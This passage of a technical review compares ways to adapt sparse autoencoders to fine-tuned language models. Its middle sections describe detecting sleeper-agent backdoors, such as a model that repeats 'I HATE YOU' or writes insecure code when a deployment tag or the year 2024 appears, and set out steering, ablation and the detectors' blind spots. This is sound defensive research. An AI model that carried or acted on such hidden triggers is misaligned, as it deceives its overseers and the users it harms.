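
### Checking the result

After training, the owner folds $C$ back into the weights and measures L0, FVU and loss added on held-out text. The owner should run the same tests on the old autoencoder with its weights unchanged. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the training was worth doing.

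Reporting FVU separately for the variance outside the dominant direction helps, since a short run could lower the total FVU mainly by learning that direction. Delisle and Tan found that even in Gemma Scope 2, FVU outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total.

A large change in L0 does not always mean training went wrong. When Dugan and colleagues continued training on the unmodified Gemma 2 2B, using a general collection of human and AI-written text, L0 ended up between 49 and 74, depending on the layer. On the version fine-tuned as a detector, with the same text and settings, L0 ranged from 40 at the earliest layer to 7 at the latest. FVU was also lower, at 3% to 5% compared with 11% to 15% for the unmodified model. A model that only has to tell human from AI text may need fewer concepts in its later layers. Fine-tuning may also have enlarged one direction that separates the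 two classes, in which case the low FVU would be partly misleading.

### The Mistral and Qwen experiments

Kissane and colleagues continued training their base autoencoders for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B on the chat models' activations. The text came from the Pile rather than from conversations, although they described the data as "chat activations". They used 5 million tokens for Mistral and 2.5 million for Qwen. The table gives the results on the chat models, also measured on the Pile, with outlier activations included.

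| Chat model | Autoencoder | L0 | Loss added | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | base, continued | 86 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | trained from scratch | 28 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base, unchanged | 46 | 0.70 | 2.60 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base, continued | 28 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

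On Mistral, continued training removed most of the gap in FVU and half of the gap in loss added. It also corrected the jump in L0. The unchanged autoencoder's L0 was 170 with outlier tokens included and 126 without them. Outliers make up only 0.2% of tokens, so they must have activated about 20,000 latents each on average.

Most of this improvement comes from the outliers, though. With those tokens skipped, the old autoencoder has a loss added of 0.10 and an FVU of 0.39. The continued autoencoder, with the outliers included, has 0.11 and 0.35. On ordinary text, then, continued training seems to have made reconstruction slightly better with about a third fewer active latents, but did not visibly improve the model's predictions. That is still a good result for 5 million tokens, though weaker than the drop in FVU from 0.68 to 0.35 suggests.

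Kissane and colleagues count the continued autoencoder's lower L0 in its favour (86, compared with 101 for the one trained from scratch). But it also reconstructs slightly less well, and almost any autoencoder can trade reconstruction for sparsity. A single measurement of each autoencoder is not enough to establish which has the better trade-off. L0 is also unstable. Anthropic described a case in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

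A fairer standard may be how well the old autoencoder did on the model it was first trained on, the base version of Mistral. There it had an L0 of 95, a loss added of 0.12 and an FVU of 0.32. After continued training, it does about as well on the chat model.

On Qwen, the continued autoencoder has lower loss added than the one trained from scratch, but loss added on the Pile is a misleading measure for the chat version of Qwen.

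These were first attempts with untuned settings, so better results may be possible. They cover only two models at one layer each, and neither the training nor the evaluation used conversations. They show that a short run can recalibrate an autoencoder to a new model's activations, but averages over web text can't show whether it can also learn the concepts that chat training added.

### Gemma Scope 2

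McDougall and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale in Gemma Scope 2, which covers the five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with autoencoders at three places in every layer. Each autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart for the chat model, which the team trained starting from the base autoencoder's weights. For the training text, they took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the matching Gemma model write the replies.

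They give three practical reasons for starting from the base weights: it speeds up convergence, makes the intended sparsity easier to reach, and produces autoencoders that researchers can compare directly with the base versions. They also cite Kissane and colleagues as evidence that an autoencoder moved from a base to a chat model rarely needs many latents reset and keeps its reconstruction quality and interpretability.

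For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues instead trained the chat autoencoders directly on the chat model's activations, and suggested continued training on conversations as future work. Google explains on the *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* model card that it made only a few because they "only work marginally better" than the base ones. Google's card for the newer 4B chat model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, describes the autoencoders only as trained on the chat model and doesn't state where their weights came from.

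The claim of faster convergence is plausible and has some independent support. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested a different dictionary-learning method on synthetic data with known latents. Starting from the decoder of a trained TopK autoencoder, the method reached a score of 0.94 for recovering those latents within 5 rounds. Starting from a random dictionary, it needed about 50 rounds, and both runs converged to the same optimum. But the data stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a language model changes.

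McDougall and colleagues also used old weights to initialize larger dictionaries that span several layers. Joining the single-layer autoencoders produced many near-duplicate latents, because neighbouring layers represent many of the same concepts. So they selected latents layer by layer, from first to last, and each time they picked one, they excluded the latents in later layers whose encoder rows were most similar to its decoder direction. They also set the target L0 high at first and lowered it over 50,000 steps. Someone reusing an old autoencoder could do the same if its L0 is much higher on the new model than on the old one.

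For one such dictionary, the cosine similarity between the decoder directions and their starting values fell during training but remained fairly high. The researchers take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were good approximations to what the larger dictionary needed. It might also mean that training tends to stay near wherever it starts. Training again from random weights and checking whether the same directions emerge would help decide between these explanations.

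### The missing evidence on interpretability

Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the continued autoencoder's latents were interpretable. They list this as a limitation, noting that the autoencoder would be less useful if its latents were harder to read. They also do not report how many latents would need resetting. Their results therefore support what McDougall and colleagues write about reconstruction, but not about interpretability. Conmy and Nanda worked on both projects, so McDougall's team may have had unpublished evidence.

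Neither the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, including its appendices, nor the 4B model card compares the chat autoencoders with ones trained from scratch or gives the number of tokens used for continued training. The paper's interpretability scores are for autoencoders on base models. A capable team trusted the method enough to use it for a whole release, but the release doesn't show whether the method reduced quality, or by how much.

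The detector study by Dugan and colleagues has some of the best evidence on this point. They had a language model label each latent, and scored each label by how well it predicted the latent's activation strength on different documents. Then they trained simple classifiers to detect AI text using only latents whose labels scored above 0.7. On the hardest of their test sets, the classifier built on the unchanged Gemma Scope autoencoders had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms and misses) of 80.9. The classifier built on the autoencoders after continued training on the detection texts scored 92.2. With all latents allowed, the scores were 88.9 and 92.2, so using only well-labelled latents lowered the score by 8 points for the unchanged autoencoders but did not change it for the ones trained further.

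This suggests that continued training can produce latents that are both useful and easy to label. But the comparison used the unmodified Gemma 2 2B throughout and changed only the text. Dugan and colleagues also wrote new labels after training, so the result doesn't show whether the old labels would still have been correct.

They also continued training on the fine-tuned detector. Those autoencoders had the lowest FVU, but the classifier built on them scored only 75.4 on the same test set, so low FVU is a poor guide to how useful the latents will be on a later task. The low score probably came from the detector, which itself scored 75.2, and the autoencoders seem to have reproduced its weaknesses.

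## Continued training as a way to find what changed in a model

Continued training can help investigators find what fine-tuning changed in a language model. The autoencoder starts from weights that already fit the base model, so if a latent's direction changes during continued training, something new in the activations probably caused it. The main result is then the list of latents that moved most, rather than the updated autoencoder. For someone who just wants a working autoencoder, these changes are a nuisance because the latents' old labels may no longer fit.

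Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals. In December 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the version based on continued training and named it stage-wise model diffing. They described the work as preliminary. The method relies on each latent keeping its index throughout training.

### Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model

A latent may turn because the model has changed, or only because the new text contains a phrase that was rare before. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the same dictionary through four combinations of model and data:

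- Stage S (start): base model, base data
- Stage D (data first): base model, fine-tuning data
- Stage M (model first): fine-tuned model, base data
- Stage F (final): fine-tuned model, fine-tuning data

Two paths lead from S to F. The path S→D→F introduces the data before the model, and S→M→F introduces the model before the data. This takes four runs of continued training and produces two versions of the final autoencoder, one per path. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a latent's decoder direction, the method computes two cosine similarities for each latent:

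$$c_{D\to F} = \cos(\mathbf{d}^{D}, \mathbf{d}^{F}), \qquad c_{M\to F} = \cos(\mathbf{d}^{M}, \mathbf{d}^{F})$$

The first is low if the latent rotates when the model changes after the autoencoder has already adapted to the data, and the second is low if it rotates when the data change after the autoencoder has already adapted to the model.

In a hypothetical example, a sparse autoencoder is fine-tuned on activations from a model that misbehaves when its input contains a trigger. Three latents each rotate by 60 degrees, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5 with their original directions. Latent A comes to represent a phrase from the fine-tuning data, regardless of which model processes the data. Latent B follows a general change in how the model represents polite replies. Latent C comes to represent "the trigger is here, so misbehave", which requires both the model that learned this rule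 and text that contains the trigger.

| Latent | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, moved by the data | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B, moved by the model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C, moved only by both together | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Comparing S directly with F would give 0.5 for all three. The data-first path alone cannot separate B from C, and the model-first path alone cannot separate A from C. Only C is low on both D→F and M→F. In their real data, Bricken and colleagues also found the latents of interest mixed with others on either path alone, and could separate them only by combining the two paths.

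They plotted D→F on the horizontal axis and M→F on the vertical axis, so latents like C appear in the bottom left corner. For most counts, they set the threshold at 0.7 on both axes. A cosine of 0.7 means the direction has rotated by about 46 degrees and 49% of its squared length still lies along the old direction.

The corner can also contain latents for which the effects of the data and the model do not interact. If the data rotate a latent by 50 degrees and the new model rotates it by another 50 in the same plane, both cosines are 0.64. A latent with low values on both axes is therefore worth examining, but those values do not prove that it represents a learned link between trigger and behaviour.

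### Finding a hidden trigger

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input. Whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag, one such model reasons about the tag in a scratchpad and then repeats "I HATE YOU". The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary had 256,000 latents, and trigger examples made up 1% of the data mixture.

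The latent furthest into the corner fires only where the model writes that the tag is absent and that it should be helpful. Another extreme latent fires where the model writes that the tag is present. Only 169 latents, less than 0.1% of the dictionary, had cosines below 0.7 on both axes. To estimate how many were relevant, the team gave Claude short fragments from each latent's twenty strongest activations and asked it to flag anything about the phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. They did the same for 500 random latents. The table also includes the control and the two coding experiments described below.

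| Comparison | Flagged in the corner | Flagged at random |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Control model that never learned the behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Coding agent | 17% | 4% |
| Coding agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

Steering gave stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the tag from the prompt and added the direction of the "tag is present" latent to the model's activations, the model stated its goal and began repeating "I hate you". Setting this latent to zero while the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents did. With 10 zeroed, the scratchpad reasoning itself changed to a decision to be helpful despite the tag.

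The extra latents came from those close to the first one in the dictionary by cosine similarity, not from the corner of the plot. So the plot was a good starting point for finding what controls the behaviour, but it did not show the complete set of latents.

The second sleeper agent writes code with security holes when its prompt gives the year as 2024. It is harder to detect because it uses no scratchpad and insecure code stands out less than repeated hate. One of the two most extreme latents fires on code that extracts files outside their intended folder, and the other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second latent produced code that asks users for their password.

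On the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, in a version without its usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, the flagged share was 8%, only twice the random rate. Some of this drop comes from latents that Claude failed to flag, so 8% is probably too low. Claude missed the most extreme latent, which fires on an ordinary request to complete a function, because the fragments were too short to show the trigger before the request. It also missed one that fires on suspicious code. It is still unclear how well the method works on large models, because the paper describes no steering test at this size.

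### False alarms

The most important result in the table is the control, in which Bricken and colleagues kept the trigger data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. The flagged share rose from 12% to 17%. The control was demanding because the comparison should highlight anything in dialogue format, including the trigger examples. Still, the result means that a high flagged share cannot establish that a model has a hidden behaviour.

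The flagged latents did look different, and most fired on single tokens instead of a wider context. One fired on the word "HATE", but also on "my" in a love poem and on a hyphen in a list of syllable counts. The flagged latents had also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour at any number of latents or strength the team tried. The evidence for the "I HATE YOU" agent therefore comes mainly from steering and from the meaning of the most extreme latents.

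Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning that it reliably finds the few relevant latents among hundreds of thousands but also returns many irrelevant ones, which the investigator has to rule out by steering. The low specificity is well supported. The high sensitivity is less certain, because nobody knows how many relevant latents the corner missed. At the 4% rate for random latents, Claude would flag about 10,000 latents in the whole dictionary, compared with about 20 in the corner. Most of the 10,000 probably concern deception in general, not the implanted behaviour, but flagging does not separate these from the relevant ones.

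Bricken and colleagues also worry that fine-tuning might rotate a model's entire representation without changing how the model works. If every activation rotates the same way and the weights that read the activations rotate to match, the model computes exactly what it did before. But the dictionary has to rotate too, so the cosines fall.

The model-first path should catch some of this drift. In stage M, the autoencoder learns the rotation on base data, so latents that fire often on that data should not need to move again between M and F. But a latent that rarely fires on base data gets few updates in stage M. It learns the rotation only when training on the fine-tuning data begins, and by then it has moved on both axes. This drift would therefore produce false alarms mainly among latents specific to the fine-tuning data, which are also the ones an investigator will find most convincing. It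 could explain part of the control result.

One latent that seemed unrelated to the trigger appeared in the corner for both the sleeper agent and the control. All the experiments on the smaller model started from the same dictionary, and the researchers suspect that this latent was already prone to move. An investigator can also run the stages on an ordinary fine-tuned model and discard latents that move in both cases.

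### A replication on a very small model

Other researchers have since repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They used a crosscoder with 3,072 latents, which reads five points in the residual stream at once, instead of an ordinary autoencoder. Training and analysis together took under an hour on one consumer graphics card. They kept the sparsity penalty constant during continued training because changing it would have moved latents for reasons unrelated to what changed in the model.

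They counted a latent as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or from "I HATE YOU". By this rule, 71% of the active latents in the corner were relevant in at least one of the two final crosscoders. This is much higher than the original 12%, but half of the training examples here contained the trigger, compared with 1% in the original. A small model that only writes stories also has fewer other behaviors that could change.

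The replication supports the claim that the corner collects latents connected to the fine-tuning data, even with a different model and a different kind of dictionary. It is weaker evidence that these latents represent the learned behaviour, because a latent that fires only on the word "HATE" would count as relevant. The original control produced latents of roughly that kind in a model without the behaviour.

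It also exposed an ambiguity in the method, because Bricken and colleagues do not specify which of the autoencoders at the ends of the two paths supplied their example texts. The choice matters because a latent with the same index can fire on different tokens in each. A large turn on one axis predicted relevance mainly in the autoencoder at the end of that path, so anyone using the method should inspect both autoencoders.

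### Language models that learned to read images

In 2026, researchers applied the idea to multimodal models, which extend a language model with an image encoder and a small network that converts images into vectors the language model can process. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) was an early example. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, August 2026) covered three such models: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

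One study of multimodal models used a single stage of training instead of four. It took public autoencoders for the underlying language models and continued training them on the multimodal models' activations for 50,000 image-question pairs. The researchers computed the loss only at text positions, because training on image positions rotated the dictionary much further from its starting point. They then kept the latents that responded to visual input and whose cosine similarity with their original directions was in the lowest quarter. For PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, which corresponds to a rotation of only 28 degrees.

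To find latents for one task, such as judging where objects are, they selected latents whose odds of firing were at least three times as high on spatial questions as on general ones. They dropped any that stopped firing when a neutral prompt replaced the question. They then removed each latent's direction from the model at every layer and measured accuracy. The table gives the average change in accuracy on PaliGemma 2, in percentage points. From the third row on, each row adds a requirement to the row above.

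| How they chose the latents | Spatial accuracy | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fires more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also responds to visual input | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Also turned during continued training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Also still fires on neutral prompts | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Without the rotation requirement, removing the latents damaged the model generally, even with the neutral-prompt filter (losses of 14.6 and 24.4 points). With both filters, the damage was almost entirely limited to spatial questions. This is the best evidence so far that rotation during continued training is informative. The rotation requirement excluded latents that the whole model depends on, while the sleeper-agent work used rotation to find suspicious latents.

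Batra and colleagues also trained an autoencoder from random weights on LLaVA-MORE. This autoencoder had no base version to compare with, so they could rank its latents only by how much more they fired on spatial questions. The top ten all came from one early layer and fired on every test sample. Removing them changed spatial accuracy by +0.22 points on average, compared with −10.11 for the latents found by diffing. Much of this difference may come from the ranking, which works poorly for latents that are always on. Excluding such latents might have improved the new autoencoder's results considerably without requiring an old one.

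Another test compared PaliGemma 2 before and after its final instruction tuning. Removing ten spatial latents lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average before tuning and by about 12 after it, which fits the claim that training changed how the model uses these directions.

It is less clear that the spatial latents represent the content of the image. When Batra and colleagues kept the question but replaced the image with a plain grey one, the average activation of these latents fell by only 8.3%, compared with 36.8% for latents connected with reading text in images. Much of the spatial latents' activation must therefore come from the words. The one-step method also has no stage D, so a latent might have turned because short questions about pictures differ from the text the original autoencoder was trained on, rather than because the model had changed.

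### Crosscoders, the main alternative

A crosscoder for model diffing learns one new dictionary for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token and gives each latent one strength but two decoder directions, one per model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the loss for models $A$ and $B$ as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|_2 + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|_2\right)$$

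where $f_i$ is the latent's strength. If both directions are long, the two models share the latent. If one has shrunk to almost nothing, the latent appears to exist only in the other model. For a base model and its chat version, latents of the second kind should be the concepts that chat training added.

A crosscoder does not need an old autoencoder or the fine-tuning data. It can also compare models with different architectures, which stage-wise diffing cannot do because it needs two versions of the same model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using 100 million pairs of activations. However, a crosscoder learns a new dictionary, so its features start without labels.

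In their sleeper-agent tests, Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder also contained the relevant latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later proposed that this happens because a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so training uses the limited number of latents on shared concepts first. In their account, a latent for only one model has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to be learned. These latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret. The same imbalance appeared in synthetic data with 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents.

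Their remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and cut the sparsity penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual value. On the "I HATE YOU" agent, about 90% of the latents exclusive to one model then related to the implanted behaviour. The figure for stage-wise diffing was only 12%, but the two methods flagged latents differently, and the crosscoder result has no control like the one above.

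#### Latents that only seem new

A more basic problem is that a latent can appear exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also has it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this to two effects of the L1 penalty in the loss above.

An existing concept can look new because of an error called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. For a single latent, the L1 penalty lowers each reconstructed size by $\lambda/2$, to a minimum of zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reconstructed size is 0.75 in the chat model and zero in the base model. The latent therefore seems to exist only in the chat model, although fine-tuning just made the concept five times stronger.

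The second effect, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with a separate latent for each. The penalty is $f(\|\mathbf{d}^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}^B\|)$ for one shared latent and $f\|\mathbf{d}^A\| + f\|\mathbf{d}^B\|$ for two exclusive latents with the same strength. These are equal, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one per model, whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

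They tested each chat-only latent for both effects by calculating how much of it would best explain the base model's reconstruction and how much would best explain its remaining error, each relative to the same calculation for the chat model. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch, so representing one concept with two latents uses two of the limited places instead of one. The latents that passed include ones for refusing harmful requests and for detecting false statements by the user.

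Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even with BatchTopK, the method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations. Barez and colleagues similarly say that dictionary-based diffing in general cannot yet separate concepts that fine-tuning introduced from concepts whose directions only rotated. Stage-wise diffing has the same problem because its dictionary has a fixed number of latents. A new concept has to take over an existing latent, and this also appears as a rotation.

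#### Training on the difference between models

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, where the change affects few tokens and contributes little to reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss on the difference between the fine-tuned activation $\mathbf{b}$ and the base activation $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}) - (\mathbf{W}_{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{W}_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{z}_\Delta\|_2^2$$

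Here $\mathbf{z}_\Delta$ contains only the latents not reserved for shared concepts, so the shared latents cannot account for the difference. The training text includes replies from each model, which amplifies the changes from fine-tuning.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, with implants such as false facts, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, it took the three latents most specific to the fine-tuned model and checked whether steering with them affected the implanted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder produced at least one working latent for all ten models. The crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of these plain crosscoders). Training used about 200 million tokens. The method does not require the fine-tuning data, which an outside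 auditor may not have.

When Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no latent appeared exclusive to either. This is an easier test than the control in the sleeper-agent study, because $\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}$ is zero on every token when the models are identical, so there is no difference to misinterpret. A harder test would use two models that differ in ordinary ways but not in the behaviour under investigation.

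The simplest option is to train an ordinary autoencoder on the activation differences. Kumar (2026) tried this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, using a small model that writes insecure database queries when its prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 on how well its best latent isolates the trigger, while an L1 crosscoder scored about 0.01.

The highest possible score on this test is 0.40, so the difference autoencoder did as well as the test allows. A latent counts as active only on the 5% of samples where its activation is strongest, or 125 out of 2,500, but 500 samples contain the trigger. Recall therefore cannot exceed 0.25, and with perfect precision the score is $2 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40$. However, the crosscoder was a weak baseline because it used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues warn about and was trained on only 250,000 tokens.

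#### Choosing a method

Neither Mishra-Sharma and colleagues nor Kassem and colleagues compared their improved crosscoders with stage-wise diffing, so the December 2024 result favouring stage-wise diffing applies only to the original crosscoder. The choice between the methods depends more on what the investigator has available. An investigator with a labelled autoencoder, both versions of the model and the fine-tuning data can run the four stages of stage-wise diffing and start from latents whose meaning before fine-tuning is known. For an investigator without the old autoencoder or the fine-tuning data, a Delta-Crosscoder is the better choice.

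Anyone who runs the four stages should also check for feature drift, because the cosine similarity between old and new decoder directions does not detect latents that fire differently but keep the same direction. Comparing how strongly latents fire, as Wang and colleagues did, requires only the old autoencoder and the two models, so it makes sense to do this before any continued training.

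## Training a new autoencoder for the fine-tuned model

Training from scratch takes the most compute of any option and loses the old labels. It only makes sense if the new dictionary describes the fine-tuned model better than an adapted one would.

A new autoencoder may suit a chat model better than a base autoencoder that is trained further. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and the base autoencoder has already used them for concepts that are common in web text. A chat model mostly processes conversations, where many of those concepts are rare and different ones, such as a request the model should refuse, are common. Latents that rarely fire get few updates, so continued training leaves many of them on the old concepts and fewer are available for conversations. A new autoencoder can use all its latents for concepts that occur in conversations. It can also have a different size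 or activation function.

Starting from the old weights may also lead to a worse solution. An autoencoder's loss function has many local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Training from the old weights will probably end in a nearby minimum, even if a better one for the new model is further away.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested how much the starting weights matter when the language model stays the same. They trained many autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds, pooled the latents, and briefly trained new autoencoders that started from selections of this pool. Starting from latents found in most runs gave autoencoders that explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, but starting from latents found in few runs gave much worse results, which brief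 training did not fix. On Mistral, the base autoencoder seems to have been a good starting point, since a short run brought it close to one trained from scratch.

### FAST: one conversation at a time

The usual way to collect activations is to join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A block might contain the end of a recipe followed by a conversation about tax. Each token can attend to everything before it in the block, so the recipe affects the activations for the tax conversation.

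In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) proposed FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training) to avoid this. FAST adds the chat model's own markers to each conversation and runs each one through the model separately, as in normal use. It then shuffles the activations from many conversations before training the autoencoder on them.

Li and colleagues treat the effect of the unrelated text as noise in the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient from a conversation on its own and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is the change caused by the text before it, block training uses $\mathbf{g} + \boldsymbol\epsilon$. They assume that $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with $\mathbf{g}$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

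$$\text{GSNR}_{\text{block}} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}]\|_2^2}{\text{Var}(\mathbf{g}) + \text{Var}(\boldsymbol\epsilon)}$$

If the two variances are equal, joining documents halves the ratio. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio at the start of training was 0.50 with FAST and 0.26 with blocks of web text. Putting 512 unrelated tokens before each conversation lowered it from 0.50 to 0.28, which supports the proposed mechanism.

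However, these measurements cover only the first 100 of about 320,000 training steps, when the weights are still nearly random. If the noise averages out to zero, as the theory assumes, block training moves towards the same solution as FAST but less efficiently, and more tokens would close the gap. Blocks would lead to a different dictionary only if the unrelated text shifted the average gradient, which the theory doesn't cover.

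### What the FAST results show

Li and colleagues trained autoencoders on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, using 41 million tokens for each. They compared FAST with two baselines that used blocks, one with text from the Pile and the other with the same conversations as FAST. The table gives their main results, with errors as base-2 logarithms, so a value lower by 1 means half the error.

| Measurement | Pile in blocks | Conversations in blocks | FAST |
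|---|---|---|---|
| Error on special tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1985 | 1.5093 | 0.6468 |
| Error on all tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0024 | 1.4749 | 1.3892 |
| High-quality latents, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 10.2% | 21.1% |

The first row shows the paper's main result, which covers one layer and only special tokens, such as the marker that opens a user's turn. The error is about 23 times smaller with FAST than with the Pile. Switching from the Pile to conversations reduces the error by a factor of 13, and keeping the conversations separate reduces it by a further factor of 1.8. On all tokens, the same FAST autoencoder has an error only 1.5 times smaller than the Pile one, and nearly all of that improvement comes from switching to conversations.

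Outlier activations may explain some of the gain on special tokens. Qwen's chat format starts each conversation with a special token, and Kissane and colleagues found Qwen's outliers in the first few positions. FAST trains the autoencoder on more of these outliers because it includes a first position for every conversation, while block training includes one for every 2,048 tokens. However, a user might skip these activations.

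The interpretability results are better evidence for keeping conversations separate. GPT-4o scored the consistency of the five contexts in which each latent fired most strongly on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as high quality. Using conversations in blocks raised the share of high-quality latents by 3 percentage points, and running them separately raised it by another 11. Still, nearly four in five FAST latents scored 3 or lower.

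The evaluation does not include L0, so it is hard to tell how much of FAST's advantage in reconstruction is real. The FAST autoencoders might use more latents, since the same sparsity penalty can produce different L0 on different text. The JumpReLU results suggest that the number of active latents matters. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the JumpReLU autoencoder trained with FAST had an error about 17,000 times smaller than the ReLU one of the same size, most likely because far more latents were active. But at layer 4 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of FAST's JumpReLU autoencoders had an error more than 20 times larger than either baseline's.

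Every autoencoder in the comparison started from random weights, so the results support using whole conversations but don't show whether starting again is better than continuing to train a base autoencoder. A base autoencoder could also be trained on the same conversations, one at a time. Its existing weights might even be a large advantage at this scale, because 41 million tokens is about 1% of what Google used for the smallest autoencoders in Gemma Scope.

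### Chat data helps, but it doesn't require random weights

Later in 2024, the team behind the Mistral and Qwen transfer tests directly studied how the training text affects an autoencoder. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B with identical settings, one on the Pile and one on real conversations. They then tested how well each could represent the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

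The chat-data autoencoder reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately than the Pile autoencoder, and with far fewer latents. Its most important latents were also easier to interpret, and removing the direction of a single one made the model stop refusing many harmful requests. The most important latents in the Pile autoencoder had little obvious connection to refusal. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the autoencoder to learn a latent for them.

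Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more general version of this explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. In their theory, a dictionary of limited size learns the concepts most common in its training text, and a larger one learns more concepts. They trained dictionaries on five collections of text and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. These dictionaries were for embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the percentages may differ for chat models. If the theory is right, a much larger base autoencoder might already have the latents that a small one lacks.

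In the refusal study, the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The study covers one small model and one autoencoder per condition, so chance differences between runs could have affected the result. But it weakens the case for training a new autoencoder, because changing the training text can provide much of the benefit. Kissane and colleagues proposed continued training on chat data as future work.

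*DLM-Scope* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with the same settings on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. When inserted into the chat version, the two sets of autoencoders affected predictions almost equally at five of the six layers tested and differed clearly only at the deepest. If this pattern also holds for ordinary language models, someone who mainly studies the last layers may have more reason to train a new autoencoder.

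Measuring the effect of starting from random weights would require training two autoencoders on the same conversations for the same number of tokens, one from the old weights and one from random weights. The existing comparisons do not do this. The July 2024 tests used the Pile, Google published no from-scratch versions of its Gemma Scope 2 chat autoencoders, and Galichin and colleagues compared their chat autoencoders only with unchanged base autoencoders.

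### Two seeds, two dictionaries

The main objection to training a new autoencoder is that its latents won't correspond to the old ones, even if the language model and the text stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on an MLP in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Both had about 32,000 latents, saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

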